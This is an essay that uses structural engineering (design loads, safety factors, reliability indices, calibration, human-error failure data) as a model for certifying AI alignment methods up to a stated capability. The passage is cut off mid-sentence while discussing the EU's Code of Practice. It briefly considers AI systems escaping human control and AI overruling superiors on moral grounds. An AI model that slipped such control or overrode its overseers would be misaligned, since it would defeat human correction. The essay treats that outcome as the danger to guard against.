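# Design loads and safety factors in structural engineering as a model for AI alignment standards

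## How engineers certify a structure for a specified load

No structure can carry an unlimited load, so structural engineers choose a load in advance, called the design load, and show that the structure can carry it with some strength to spare. They accept a small chance that it will fail anyway. A bridge with a 40-ton limit counts as safe even though an 80-ton truck might bring it down.

An engineer may approve a bridge for a stated load. Perhaps AI developers and regulators could judge alignment methods the same way, with a regulator approving a method for a stated use and a stated level of capability. An alignment method is a technique meant to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, such as training the system on people's ratings of its answers. Capability is what the system is able to do, whatever it is inclined to do. The alternative is to require that the method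 work at any level of capability, including levels that nobody has built yet. Borrowing the engineering approach requires knowing what engineers actually do, which involves more statistics and more conditions than the term "safety factor" implies.

### Loads, resistance and limit states

Engineers sort loads by source. Dead load is the weight of the structure and whatever stays attached to it, such as drywall and floor tiles. Live load comes from things that come and go with use, such as people, furniture and vehicles. Environmental loads come from outside the structure. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) publishes the main American loading standard, ASCE 7, whose current edition is ASCE 7-22, from 2022. The society's online lookup tool covers eight environmental hazards: earthquake, wind, tornado, ice, rain, flood, snow and tsunami.

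Some of these loads are much easier to determine than others. A designer can add up dead load from the drawings and calculate a water tank's heaviest load from its volume. The load on an office floor is harder to determine. In *Factors of safety*, the structural engineer who blogs as Dr. Drang (2025) points out that a designer could assume an office stacked with paper from floor to ceiling and get beams that never break, but no client would pay for the building. ASCE 7 gives 50 pounds per square foot for offices. Some offices exceed that figure, but the committee chose it as a sensible value to use with the standard's other rules, so even this ordinary design load is partly a decision about cost.

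The other quantity in the comparison is resistance, also called strength or capacity, which is the load a structure or member can carry before it fails. Resistance is uncertain too, because steel varies from batch to batch, dimensions have tolerances, and the equations that predict strength from a drawing simplify how the metal behaves.

Engineers define failure in terms of limit states, the conditions beyond which a structure no longer does its job. The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC) *Specification for Structural Steel Buildings* (2016), the American standard for steel buildings, distinguishes strength limit states, such as collapse or fracture, from serviceability limit states, such as a floor that sags or vibrates too much for the people on it. One member usually has several limit states. A beam can bend so far that it does not spring back, roll over sideways, crumple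 locally where its metal is thin, or tear loose at its bolts and welds. The designer has to check all of these, because the one reached at the smallest load determines how much the beam can carry.

The factor of safety is resistance divided by design load. In Dr. Drang's example, a one-inch wire rope with a strength of 103,400 pounds holds a 20,000-pound weight, which gives a factor of about 5.2. At a factor of exactly 1, the rope would just hold if the engineer knew the load and the strength perfectly. Engineers ask for more than 1 because they know neither that well, and some call the number a "factor of ignorance".

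### One hanger, two methods

American steel designers may choose between two ways of providing a safety margin. The older is allowable stress design, which AISC now calls allowable strength design. The designer adds up the loads without increasing them, divides the member's calculated strength by a single factor of safety, and checks that the result is at least as large as the total load. That one factor has to account for loads larger than expected, weaker steel, errors in the analysis, and how bad the failure would be.

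Load and resistance factor design splits the margin. The designer multiplies each load by its own load factor, larger for the less predictable loads, and multiplies the calculated strength by a resistance factor that is usually below 1. For ordinary gravity loads the combination is

1.2 × dead load + 1.6 × live load ≤ resistance factor × calculated strength.

Live load gets the bigger multiplier because it is harder to predict than the weight of the building.

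Suppose a hanger, a flat steel bar bolted at its ends, holds up part of a floor. It carries a dead load of 20,000 pounds and a live load of 40,000, and its steel yields (stretches permanently) at 50,000 pounds per square inch and breaks at 65,000. Engineers check two limit states, yielding along the bar's whole length and rupture at the bolt holes, where there is less metal. The factors of safety are 1.67 for yielding and 2.00 for rupture, and the corresponding resistance factors are 0.90 and 0.75. AISC kept these values in its 2022 edition, and the capacities in Bentley's *V. AISC 360-22 C Tension*, a worked check for the company's design software, reflect them. Rupture needs the larger margin because yielding stretches the bar and gives warning, whereas rupture can be sudden.

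Under allowable stress design, the total load is 60,000 pounds. To guard against yielding, the bar needs a calculated strength of 60,000 × 1.67 = 100,200 pounds, which requires a cross-section of 2.00 square inches. To guard against rupture, it needs 60,000 × 2.00 = 120,000 pounds, which requires 1.85 square inches of metal left beside the holes.

Under load and resistance factor design, the factored load is 1.2 × 20,000 + 1.6 × 40,000 = 88,000 pounds. To resist yielding, the member needs a nominal strength of 88,000 / 0.90 = 97,800 pounds, which takes a cross-section of 1.96 square inches. To resist rupture, it needs 88,000 / 0.75 = 117,300 pounds, which takes 1.80 square inches at the holes.

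The two methods differ by about 2%. In practice the bolt holes would matter more than this difference, since a hole for a three-quarter-inch bolt through a half-inch bar removes more than 0.4 square inches. A bar with a cross-section of 2.00 square inches would pass the yielding check and fail the rupture check by either method.

The close agreement is deliberate. When AISC brought in the newer method in 1986, its committee tuned the factors to match the older one wherever live load is three times dead load. With a dead load D and a live load 3D, the newer method requires a strength of (1.2D + 4.8D) / φ = 6D/φ, where φ is the resistance factor. The older requires 4D times the factor of safety. Setting the two equal makes the factor of safety 1.5/φ, and 1.5/0.90 is 1.67 while 1.5/0.75 is 2.00. Away from that ratio the methods drift apart, as four hangers with the same total load of 60,000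 pounds show:

| Dead load (lb) | Live load (lb) | Strength needed against yielding, allowable stress design (lb) | Strength needed against yielding, load and resistance factor design (lb) | Overall factor of safety in the newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45,000 | 15,000 | 100,200 | 86,700 | 1.44 |
| 20,000 | 40,000 | 100,200 | 97,800 | 1.63 |
| 15,000 | 45,000 | 100,200 | 100,000 | 1.67 |
| 5,000 | 55,000 | 100,200 | 104,400 | 1.74 |

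The older method treats all four bars alike, while the newer one lets the designer use less steel where most of the load is accurately known weight and requires more where most of it is crowds and furniture. According to AISC's commentary, the traditional factors came from experience alone and had not changed in over 50 years. The buildings stood up well enough, but nobody knew how safe they were. Splitting the margin let the committee aim for a chosen level of reliability.

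Real structures also face several variable loads at once, such as wind, snow and crowds. Designers set one of these loads at its lifetime maximum and the others at the values expected on an ordinary day, rather than adding all the maximums together. AISC reports that research supports this as a description of how loads combine on real structures. The method depends on an easily missed assumption that the loads are independent, so that an extreme wind is no more likely when the building is full.

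An engineer has to know whether a load contributes to a failure or resists it before choosing the load factor. When a building's own weight, its dead load, keeps wind from tipping it over, the designer multiplies that load by 0.9 instead of 1.2, because overestimating the weight would make the building seem more stable than it is.

### Return periods

Wind, floods and similar hazards have no obvious maximum to design for, so engineers choose a design load by how often they expect it to be exceeded. A load's return period is the inverse of the chance that a larger load occurs in a given year. A 100-year flood, for example, has a 1% chance of being exceeded in any year, and two floods of that size can occur in consecutive years.

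What matters to an owner is the chance over the life of the building. If T is the return period in years, the chance of getting through one year without an exceedance is 1 − 1/T. The chance of getting through n years is that number multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one exceedance is

1 − (1 − 1/T)^n.

A 100-year load has a 39% chance of being exceeded over 50 years, and a 700-year load has a chance of about 7%. Both figures assume that every year carries the same risk and that one year's weather doesn't affect the next.

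ASCE 7-22 sorts buildings into four risk categories by how much harm their failure would do, and ASCE's *Wind Hazard Maps for Long Return Periods*, an appendix to the standard, lists the return period of the design wind for each. New York City's building code, in its section on *Basic design wind speed*, uses the same return periods and attaches local speeds to them:

| Risk category | Typical structures | Return period of design wind | Chance of exceedance in 50 years | Design gust in New York City |
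|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Barns, minor storage buildings | 300 years | 15% | 110 mph |
| II | Most houses, offices and shops | 700 years | 7% | 117 mph |
| III | Schools, large assembly halls | 1,700 years | 3% | 127 mph |
| IV | Hospitals, fire stations | 3,000 years | 1.7% | 132 mph |

Some structures must be designed for rarer loads. American rules require certain liquefied natural gas plants to be designed for a 10,000-year wind, which has a 0.5% chance of being exceeded in 50 years.

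In New York, the design wind speed for Category IV is only 20% higher than for Category I, but its yearly chance of being exceeded is one-tenth as large. Wind force grows with the square of the speed, so the hospital must resist about 44% more force than the barn. This increase reduces the chance of exceedance so much because very strong winds become rare quickly as the speed goes up. For a hazard whose extremes became rare more slowly, designing for 44% more force would reduce that chance much less.

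No airport has 700 years of wind records, so engineers estimate the speed of a 700-year wind statistically. *Lost in Load Factors*, an article in the structural engineering trade journal *Structure*, reports that the estimates draw on more than 500 weather stations, each with at least 15 years of records. Analysts fit a curve to the recorded winds and extend it to rarer, stronger ones. On the hurricane coasts, where there are even fewer records of direct hits, they simulate storms on a computer. Outside the hurricane regions, the standard error published by ASCE is roughly 7 to 9 mph for a 700-year wind and 10 to 13 mph for a 10,000-year wind. Uncertainty grows as loads become rarer, but for wind it stays small enough to design around.

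In 2023, ASCE's *Supplement 2 for Minimum Design Loads and Associated Criteria for Buildings* changed the design flood for Risk Categories II, III and IV from the 100-year flood to the 500-year flood, but kept the 100-year flood for Category I. The change lowers the chance that the design flood will be exceeded over 50 years from 39% to just under 10%.

Before the change, engineers on the committee already knew that the 100-year flood fell short of the reliability the rest of the standard aimed for. Earlier editions doubled the flood force in exposed coastal zones to make up the difference, according to Structure magazine's *Major Changes to ASCE 7-22 Flood Loads*. But doubling the force didn't account for higher water, so a building could be strong enough for twice the force at the expected water level and still have its ground floor below the level a rarer flood would reach. Designers needed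 to work out what the rarer flood would be like instead of relying on a larger margin for the load they expected.

### Rated loads and limit loads

Mechanical engineers use the same principle under different names. A crane has a rated load, the most its manufacturer permits an operator to lift. For a mobile crane, the manufacturer gives rated loads in a chart, because the safe load drops as the boom reaches further out. An operator who relies only on the chart's largest figure can tip the crane over with a much lighter load.

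Aircraft designers use a limit load, the highest load they expect the aircraft to meet in service, and an ultimate load, normally 1.5 times that. The structure must carry the limit load without harmful permanent bending and the ultimate load without breaking, which manufacturers show partly by loading full-size wings on the ground. The factor of 1.5 is much lower than the wire rope's 5.2 because an aircraft built with the rope's margin might be too heavy to fly. The industry compensates for the smaller margin with strict quality control and scheduled inspection, so 1.5 is adequate only if the aircraft's owner keeps up the maintenance.

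### What a certificate covers

For an American building, a licensed engineer of record seals the drawings and the local authority issues permits. For an aircraft design, the regulator issues a type certificate. Both approvals amount to a conditional statement that the structure has an acceptably small chance of reaching a limit state during its design life, provided that loads stay within those specified and people build, use and maintain it as the designer assumed. A similar certificate for an alignment method would have to specify the system's capability, the intended tasks and setting, and how long the approval lasts before review.

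Engineers certify a structure for a particular load and use. ASCE 7 specifies a live load of 50 pounds per square foot for an office and 150 for a library stack room. An owner who fills an office floor with bookshelves triples the live load without changing the structure, so the original approval does not show whether the floor will hold. The safety factor of 1.67 covers uncertainty about the office, and the owner cannot treat it as spare capacity. The floor needs a new evaluation, and AISC devotes an appendix to the testing and analysis of existing structures.

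Approving a design also assumes that it will be built as designed. According to AISC's commentary, the load combinations "do not account for gross error or negligence." Chad Morrison, an engineer writing in a safety column for ASCE, describes the molasses tank that burst in Boston in January 1919 and killed 21 people. The owner had specified a factor of safety of 3, but steel was scarce because of the war and the fabricator used thinner plate, so the true factor was about 1.8. No engineer or inspector ever examined the finished tank. It leaked for three years, and the owner had it painted brown to hide the leaks. A factor of 1.8 is still above the 1.67 that steel designers use against yielding today, but years of filling and emptying had fatigued the metal, and on the day it burst there was probably also a sudden freeze and gas from warm molasses fermenting inside.

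The last condition is how long the building stands. ASCE 7-22 assumes a default life of 50 years, but owners rarely demolish a sound building at that age. The chance that a 700-year wind is exceeded rises from 7% over 50 years to 13% over 100. Both that calculation and the ASCE wind maps assume a stable climate. *An Investigation of Climate Change Effects on Design Wind Speeds* (Hintermaier and Lin, 2024) used simulated storms to model winds in hurricane-exposed American counties under high greenhouse gas emissions. It estimated that the 50-year wind along the Gulf and Atlantic coasts would strengthen by around 10% on average over this century. In that scenario, a school designed correctly to Category III today would have no more protection than a Category I barn in up to 54% of the coastal counties, depending on when it is built and how long it stands.

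## How the size of a safety margin is calculated

Until the 1960s, American code committees set safety factors by judgment, guided by what had held up in the past. Bruce Ellingwood, an engineer who later helped replace this practice, describes it in *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a history from NIST, the US national standards institute.

Each material had its own customary limit. According to the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), timber designers limited stress to 20 to 25% of the strength of small, flawless test pieces, while the 1951 concrete code allowed 22.5 to 45% of the concrete's strength. These limits reflected engineers' sense of how much each material varied. Committees learned from collapses, usually in public, and mostly let the factors gradually fall over the twentieth century. Ellingwood thinks this works well as long as the technology changes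 slowly enough for experience to catch up. AI systems change too fast for a regulator to count on experience catching up.

Even for familiar structures, the margin could be thinner than the customary factor implied. The Bureau's engineers give the example of a wall whose own weight presses on its windward edge with 400 pounds per square inch while the design wind pulls on it with 500. The net pull is 100, and the material can take 200, so the factor of safety appears to be 2. But if the wind force rises by 20%, the pull becomes 600 − 400 = 200 and the wall cracks. Engineers have blamed this effect for the collapse of the cooling towers at Ferrybridge in England.

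### Load and strength as random variables

In the 1940s Alfred Freudenthal proposed that engineers treat load and strength as random variables, quantities that vary from case to case in a way statistics can describe. Freudenthal (1956) set out procedures for calculating factors of safety from the costs involved and the expected variation in loads and materials. In *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* he dismissed designing for zero probability of failure as unrealistic. Freudenthal, Garretts and Shinozuka (1966) summarized the work of an ASCE committee on the subject in *The Analysis of Structural Safety* and offered the probability of failure as a possible measure of safety.

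The simplest version of the calculation uses the averages of the strength R and the load S, written μR and μS, and their standard deviations, σR and σS, which measure how widely R and S spread around their averages. The structure fails when the load exceeds the strength, so that R − S is less than zero.

Suppose that R and S are independent and that each follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. Then R − S is normal too. Its average is μR − μS. The squares of the standard deviations of independent quantities add, so its standard deviation is √(σR² + σS²). The reliability index, β, is the number of these standard deviations that separate the average of R − S from zero:

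β = (μR − μS) / √(σR² + σS²)

The chance of failure, written Φ(−β), is the chance that a normal variable falls more than β standard deviations below its average. Statistics textbooks have tables of its values.

Take a beam with an average strength of 200 and an average load of 100, in any unit, and standard deviations of 20 for both. Then β = 100 / √(400 + 400) = 3.54, and the chance of failure is about 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. Now let the load vary more, with a standard deviation of 40. β drops to 100 / √(400 + 1,600) = 2.24, and the chance of failure rises to about 0.013, or 1 in 79. The factor of safety is 2 in both cases, yet the second beam is some sixty times as likely to fail. (The factor here compares averages. Codes usually compare a design load above the average with a calculated strength below it, which gives a smaller factor for the same beam.)

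The formula also shows where extra effort would help. If the second beam's steel had no variation in strength, β would rise only to 2.5 and the chance of failure would fall by about half, because most of the uncertainty lies in the load. To get back to a failure chance of 1 in 5,000 by adding steel, the designer would need an average strength of 258, a factor of safety of about 2.6.

*Load and Resistance Factor Design*, an article published by AISC, gives 2 to 6 as the typical range of β and says that each one-unit increase cuts the chance of failure very roughly tenfold. Under a normal distribution the drop is steeper, about 17-fold as β rises from 2 to 3 and 43-fold from 3 to 4.

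The American rule for snow loads used to have the same fault as the two beams. Designers multiplied the 50-year snow load by 1.6 everywhere in the country, a factor averaged from eight locations. Structure magazine's *What Has Changed and Why?* compares Minneapolis and Baltimore, whose heaviest recorded snow loads are similar. Minneapolis gets a fairly heavy load most winters, so its heaviest load is not far above its usual one. In Baltimore the snow usually melts between storms, but in an unusually cold winter snow from several big storms could pile up, and the 50-year load is a poor guide to how heavy it would be.

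For ASCE 7-22, researchers calculated a separate snow load for each of nearly 8,000 measuring sites so that buildings at every site would have the same chance of failure. Baltimore's factored load for ordinary buildings rose from 40 to 60 pounds per square foot, while loads may fall in cities with reliably snowy winters. Analysts priced two metal buildings, a type especially sensitive to snow, and found that the new Baltimore load raised the total cost by about 1%.

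### Calibration to existing buildings

A committee that can calculate the chance of failure still has to decide how large a chance to accept. In the summer of 1979, Ellingwood brought Theodore Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell to the National Bureau of Standards to write load factors that would work for every building material. They took their targets from existing buildings, a procedure engineers call calibration.

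They first gathered statistics on loads and strengths and calculated β for steel, concrete, masonry, timber and aluminum members that just satisfied the codes of the day. The values ranged from 1.5 for some metal members in tension to more than 7 for certain masonry walls, which shows how uneven the customary factors had been. Many common beams and columns fell between 2.5 and 3.0, and engineers generally considered those designs satisfactory. The team therefore aimed for a β of 3.0 under dead load combined with live load or snow, 2.5 when wind was included and 1.75 for earthquakes.

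Next the team looked for a single set of load factors that would come close to those targets. For each material and mix of loads, they calculated the strength a member would need to hit the target exactly and the strength that a trial set of factors would require. They squared the difference between the two and gave more weight to the mixes they thought most common. The best factors were those with the smallest weighted total. The weights were the team's own estimates, with little survey data to support them.

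The team then adjusted the calculated factors to suit the people who would use them. The calculations gave a factor of about 1.10 for dead load, but the team doubted that the profession would accept one that low and set it at 1.2. For live load and snow, both 1.6 and 1.7 worked, and the team chose 1.6 because it gave the committees for steel, concrete and other materials more freedom in setting resistance factors. The hanger calculation earlier used the same 1.2 and 1.6. The national load standard adopted the team's factors in 1982, and NIST reports that they had barely changed two decades later. Committees for American highway bridges followed the same procedure.

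Over 50 years, the target β of 3.0 for furniture and snow corresponds to a failure chance of about 0.13%, the target of 2.5 for wind to 0.6%, and the target of 1.75 for earthquakes to 4%. The team did not take these figures to mean that earthquakes posed thirty times the risk of furniture and snow. Buildings did not seem to be having as much trouble in wind and earthquakes as the lower targets implied, and the team suspected that the simplified calculations missed real sources of strength, such as walls and cladding that help the frame carry the load. They said that the profession should either justify the gap or raise the factors, but declined to settle the matter themselves.

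The value of 1.75 therefore comes from applying the calculation to buildings that engineers already trusted, not from a judgment about how much earthquake risk is tolerable. An advantage of this calibration is that errors in the statistics partly cancel, because the same errors enter the calculation for old and new buildings. But the method needs a large stock of designs with a known record, and a committee writing a standard for alignment methods would have no comparable stock of methods that had been in use for decades.

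### Targets in current codes

The first chapter of ASCE 7-22 sets targets that depend on a building's risk category and how it would fail. For an ordinary building whose members would bend and give warning, the target is a β of 3.0 over 50 years, which Structure magazine converts to a failure chance of 3 in 100,000 per year. The figures agree, since Φ(−3.0) is 0.00135 and a fiftieth of that is 0.000027. If the United States has about 10,000 communities, that rate would mean a failure from too much snow in one of them about every three years.

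The code demands more where a failure would come without warning or set off a wider collapse:

| Risk category | Failure gives warning and stays local | Failure is sudden or spreads widely | Failure is sudden and spreads widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (barns, minor storage) | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| II (most houses, offices and shops) | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| III (schools, large assembly halls) | 3.25 | 3.75 | 4.25 |
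| IV (hospitals, fire stations) | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

The table's target chances of failure over 50 years range from about 1 in 160 at the top left to about 1 in 290,000 at the bottom right. The table excludes earthquakes, tsunamis and extraordinary events such as explosions. ASCE added separate target tables for tsunamis and extraordinary loads in the 2022 edition.

The European standard EN 1990 bases its targets only on the consequences of failure. For a 50-year period, it recommends a β of 3.3 for structures such as farm buildings, 3.8 for homes and offices, and 4.3 for structures such as grandstands and concert halls. For an office, 3.8 corresponds to a failure chance of about 1 in 14,000, compared with 1 in 740 for the American target of 3.0. β depends heavily on assumptions about how loads and strengths vary, and each committee made its own, so these figures don't show that European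 offices are nineteen times safer.

### Why the probabilities are notional

The National Bureau of Standards team called the failure probability calculated from β "notional." An engineer can use it to compare two designs if the statistics behind both come from the same method, but it does not predict how many buildings in a thousand will collapse.

One reason is that the answer depends on the far ends of the distributions, where data are scarce. The first beam above had a 0.0002 chance of failure if load and strength are normally distributed. If both are instead lognormal, a lopsided distribution with a longer tail of high values, the chance is about 0.0007, three and a half times as large, even with the same averages and standard deviations. An engineer with a few dozen measurements may be unable to tell which distribution is right. Snow records in the United States cover well under 150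 years, and in many places under 50, while the target for an ordinary building implies one failure in about 30,000 years.

The value of β also depends on the method used to calculate it. In one worked example, a steel beam carries a fixed load, and the strength of the metal and the dimensions of the cross-section are uncertain. An early, simple method gave a β of 3.97 when the failure condition was written in terms of bending strength and 4.28 when an equivalent condition was written in terms of stress. The implied chances of failure differ almost fourfold. A better method, which finds the likeliest combination of values at which the beam would fail and accounts for the shapes of the distributions, gave 5.14 for both conditions. That implies a chance of failure about 260 times smaller than a β of 3.97 does. Code committees can tolerate these differences between methods because they use one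 method throughout.

A more serious problem is that the calculation covers only the variables put into it. The team acknowledged the tacit assumption that the model already includes every uncertainty in the design. A type of load missing from the model adds nothing to the calculated chance of failure, however often it occurs. Ordinary variation in workmanship can be included as a wider spread in strength. In the team's figures, β for a typical brick wall falls from 7.4 to 4.7 if nobody inspects the bricklaying. But the distributions do not describe a structure with a gross error, such as a load the designer forgot or a connection the crew left out.

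### Human error in real failures

Gross errors matter more than anything in the formula. Terwel, Boot and Nelisse (2014), in *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases*, combined three Dutch collections totalling 741 cases: 401 incidents from a construction newspaper, 189 mistakes that people in the industry reported confidentially, and 151 disputes that went to arbitration. They attributed about 90% of the failures to human error.

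Many of the cases behind that figure were not collapses. About half of the newspaper incidents and 27% of the arbitration cases involved a partial or total collapse, while 84% of the confidential reports concerned mistakes that someone caught before they did any damage. The confidential system also collected only mistakes, so its share of human error is 100% by definition. The other two collections are better evidence, and they support the same conclusion. Errors in design, construction or use accounted for 83% of the newspaper cases with a known type of error and 93% of the arbitration cases.

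Older surveys from other countries had similar results. *Design of safe timber structures* (Frühwald, Serrano and colleagues, 2007) reproduces a breakdown by an investigator named Walker, who sorted the main causes of failure by whether a larger safety factor would have helped. It would not have helped for 90% of them. In the largest group, 36%, the designer had misjudged the loads or how the structure would behave. Walker attributed 4% to the kind of deficient materials and workmanship that resistance factors cover, and none to the unlucky variations or combinations of loads that load factors cover.

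Matousek and Schneider surveyed 800 cases of damage to find out whether anyone had considered the influence that triggered it. Among the cases with a recorded answer, nobody had considered it in 26%, people had considered it incorrectly or insufficiently in 42%, and they had knowingly accepted the risk in 22%. In the remaining 10%, the investigators could not tell.

Safety factors may be the reason that failures from ordinary variation are rare, so these numbers don't show that the factors do little good. A survey of failures leaves out the buildings that a margin saved. The surveys do show that raising the factors further would prevent few of the failures that still happen. In a Finnish exhibition hall whose roof fell under about a quarter of its design snow load, workers had fitted only 7 of the 33 dowels in a critical joint. If a joint's strength is proportional to its number of dowels,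 making up for the missing dowels would take nearly five times the normal strength in every joint of every roof, since nobody knows in advance which joint will be defective.

Frühwald and colleagues warn that the surveys are always incomplete and biased, because the people involved often have strong reasons to hide what happened. Investigators also classify causes differently. In *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety* (2023), Ren, Terwel and van Gelder reviewed 216 publications and reported that many studies attribute 60 to 90% of structural failures to human error. They also object to ending an investigation at "human error", since a mistake in a drawing may result from a rushed schedule or a client who would not pay for checking.

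If the calculations leave out the main cause of failure, buildings are surprisingly safe. Terwel and colleagues counted 43 deaths from structural failure in 17 years of newspaper reports, 38 of them during construction or rebuilding. Residents' risk of death was roughly 1 in 90 million per year, far below the 1 in 100,000 that Dutch engineers treat as acceptable for existing buildings, although the period happened to include no major disaster. Terwel and colleagues offer two explanations. Real structures are usually stronger than calculated, because materials exceed their specifications and other parts of the frame can take up the load. Structures also tend to crack or sag before they fall. In at least 168 of the newspaper cases, people could have seen signs before the full damage occurred, though it is often hard to tell a warning crack from a harmless one. When large cracks appeared in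 a concrete deck at a plaza in Amsterdam, the authorities evacuated the surrounding shops and homes, and the loss was only financial.

Since the 1980s researchers have tried to include human error in the calculation, for example by treating mistakes as random events that change a structure's strength or add new ways for it to fail. Reliable error rates for designers and builders are hard to find, and Terwel and colleagues concluded that these attempts had not yet given satisfactory results. The European codes deal with error separately, through quality assurance: independent checks of the design, supervision on site and inspection of the finished work. Terwel and colleagues judged that the calculations generally lead to safe structures, usually with strength to spare, but that quality assurance too often fails.

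## The case for judging alignment methods against a stated load

Every bridge would fail under a large enough load, so that fact can't help an engineer choose between them. The same may be true of alignment methods. Nobody has shown that any method works at every level of capability, so a regulator who rejected methods because they would fail on systems far more capable than any in use would have to reject them all. People would still use AI systems, with no stated limit on what the methods behind them can handle.

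It is more useful to ask up to what point an alignment method works, and how sure anyone can be of that, than whether it always works. A method that keeps a coding assistant within its instructions is worth having even if it would fail on a system able to run a company alone. Stating the limit also helps people decide what to do next, just as a truck driver learns more from a posted weight limit than from an engineer's opinion that no bridge is perfectly safe.

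### Specifications with error tolerances

Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's Head of Mission Alignment, argued for this approach on Twitter. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes quotes two of the posts to disagree with them in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do whatever a capable person can.) In 2021 Achiam wrote that the field would "get there" if it adopted the safety practices common in other engineering professions. Achiam shared the worry that AI could cause human extinction, but thought the others who held it were making one of the dumbest mistakes ever by rejecting those practices wholesale. In 2022 Achiam added that the most important task was to write a specification, and imagined hundreds of pages setting out specific behaviors and "acceptable error tolerances" for each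 area of application.

The tolerances matter as much as the list of behaviors. Without them, a system that breaks a rule once in ten attempts and one that breaks it once in ten million both fail the specification. Tolerances let a developer say which is good enough for drafting emails and which for running a power station.

Byrnes replies that nobody could write such a specification for an AI that founds and runs a company on its own, since nobody knows in advance what it should be doing. A supporter of Achiam can answer that structural engineers don't describe everything a beam should do either. They list its limit states and check that it doesn't reach them. Drawing on the methods of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies industrial accidents, one commenter on Byrnes's post similarly suggests that designers specify the outcomes they want to prevent and the conditions that make those outcomes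 possible. If lightning must not strike a machine, for example, the design should rule out the machine being outdoors in a thunderstorm. Another commenter would start with narrow targets, such as a 99.99% success rate against certain kinds of hack in a single response. Car engineers similarly make each vehicle safer without first solving every problem that traffic causes in a city.

Achiam's case, as Byrnes quotes it, is more a proposal than a demonstration, because it consists of two short posts with no sample page of the specification. Developers have since taken up the idea of a written specification but have been slower to adopt error tolerances. According to a third commenter, a large part of the safety work on systems like ChatGPT is now writing a huge document on how the model should behave, which grows as models become more capable.

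### How capable a system the method must handle

Even a specification with tolerances leaves open how capable the system may be. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, a set of notes by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, begins with a standard he picked up from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, early writers on the subject. Under this standard, people will have solved alignment when they can build an AI they would happily give more or less unlimited power. Carlsmith calls this "the wrong standard to focus on."

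Carlsmith considers the alignment problem solved if people build superintelligent agents, meaning AI systems vastly better than humans at almost every mental task, and can safely get the main benefits of those systems without losing control to them. Because this standard requires only the main benefits, it allows some drawbacks, such as AI systems that run 10% slower.

Carlsmith's notes divide any AI safety goal into six parts: the capabilities the system should have, the things it must not do, the work people want from it, how well the method competes with less careful ones, how confident people want to be that all this holds, and how confident they want to be that the method would also work on more capable systems. This list is close to a template for a certificate, with the first part stating a load and the second listing the limit states. Carlsmith says neither kind of confidence is strictly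 necessary, because a system can be safe even if no one can prove it, and the method that made it safe doesn't have to work on its successors.

In a later essay also titled *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith names several stricter standards and declines to adopt them. "Safety at all scales" would require that people can safely progress to the most powerful AI anyone could build. "Permanent safety" would require that they never lose control afterwards. "Complete alignment" would require AI systems that fully share the values people would hold after ideal reflection.

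Carlsmith's argument against the first of these is the most useful to a regulator. He argues that people today are badly placed to foresee the problems of the most powerful possible AI, and that there is no reason to assume one technique has to work at every scale. They would do better to make the first superintelligent systems safe and then use those systems' help with the next ones. If the systems report that they can't find a safe way to go further, people will have to deal with that, but they would have been unlikely to find a way by themselves. Similarly, a town can open a bridge designed for its current trucks before it designs the stronger one it will need if trucks get heavier.

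This supports a fixed limit, but a very high one. Carlsmith wants methods that work on superintelligence, far more than a certificate for a coding assistant would cover. The plan also needs the first superintelligent systems to be willing to help keep later systems safe, so those systems have to be trustworthy on the task that people are least able to check. Carlsmith's relaxed view of proof also would not suit a regulator. A building's owner only needs it to stand, but the engineer who signs the drawings has to show beforehand that it will.

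Carlsmith also warns that meeting this standard is not enough when developers are racing each other, because a less careful developer may lose control of its own system. Certification has the same weakness, since it covers only systems whose developers apply for it.

### Compliance to a chosen number of nines

Boaz Barak's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) comes closest to treating alignment as an engineering requirement. Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, argues that the aim should be "robust reasonable compliance" with a written specification, rather than an AI that loves humanity and works out the rest from there. The AI should follow the specification exactly where it is clear and, where it has gaps, follow its spirit as a jury of ordinary people would understand it. It should do this even when an attacker has written part of what it reads.

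Barak takes the law as his model. Countries run on hundreds of thousands of pages of rules, with courts to settle the contradictions, and nobody tries to derive every ruling from one moral principle. Similarly, a structural engineer looks up the live load for an office instead of reasoning from a duty to protect the public. Barak accepts the drawback that an AI that complies with its specification would not overrule its superiors on moral grounds, even in a case like Stanislav Petrov's. In 1983 Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm and did not pass it up the chain of command as an attack.

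For high-stakes uses, Barak wants developers to be able to reach any chosen number of "nines" (99.9% is three nines), perhaps by spending more on safety as the required reliability rises. For comparison, commercial aviation has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, or seven nines. At the same failure rate per action, an AI system that took a billion actions a day would fail about 60 times a day. A number of nines therefore means little until someone states what counts as one trial and how many there will be.

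Barak acknowledges that this is far off. Nobody yet knows how to achieve compliance to a chosen number of nines, make it hold against attackers, or automatically find the contradictions in a long specification. Aviation also had more time to improve. Fatalities per passenger-kilometer took 50 years to fall about a hundredfold, whereas AI may go from the equivalent of bicycles to spaceships in a decade. Airlines can also measure safety by counting safe landings, but an AI that does many kinds of work can go wrong in as many ways as people can.

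The argument depends on two of Barak's other opinions. He thinks future systems will largely be scaled-up versions of present ones, so what developers learn about today's loads will still apply. He also thinks humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence. The second opinion matters because an engineering standard always tolerates some chance of failure. A society can accept that chance for office buildings because one collapse leaves the rest of the city standing. If a single failure of an AI system could be final, the tolerated chance would have to be far smaller than in any building code, and nobody could correct the standard after a failure.

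### The safety margin in the EU's code of practice

European regulators have already written down part of this approach. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts had drafted. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. This threshold determines which developers must assess their models, but not how safe the models must be.

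Under Measure 4.1, a developer sorts each major risk into tiers, normally defined by what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above anything the model has reached. The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, and must include a safety margin in that decision. The margin has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty, and all three have counterparts in steel design:

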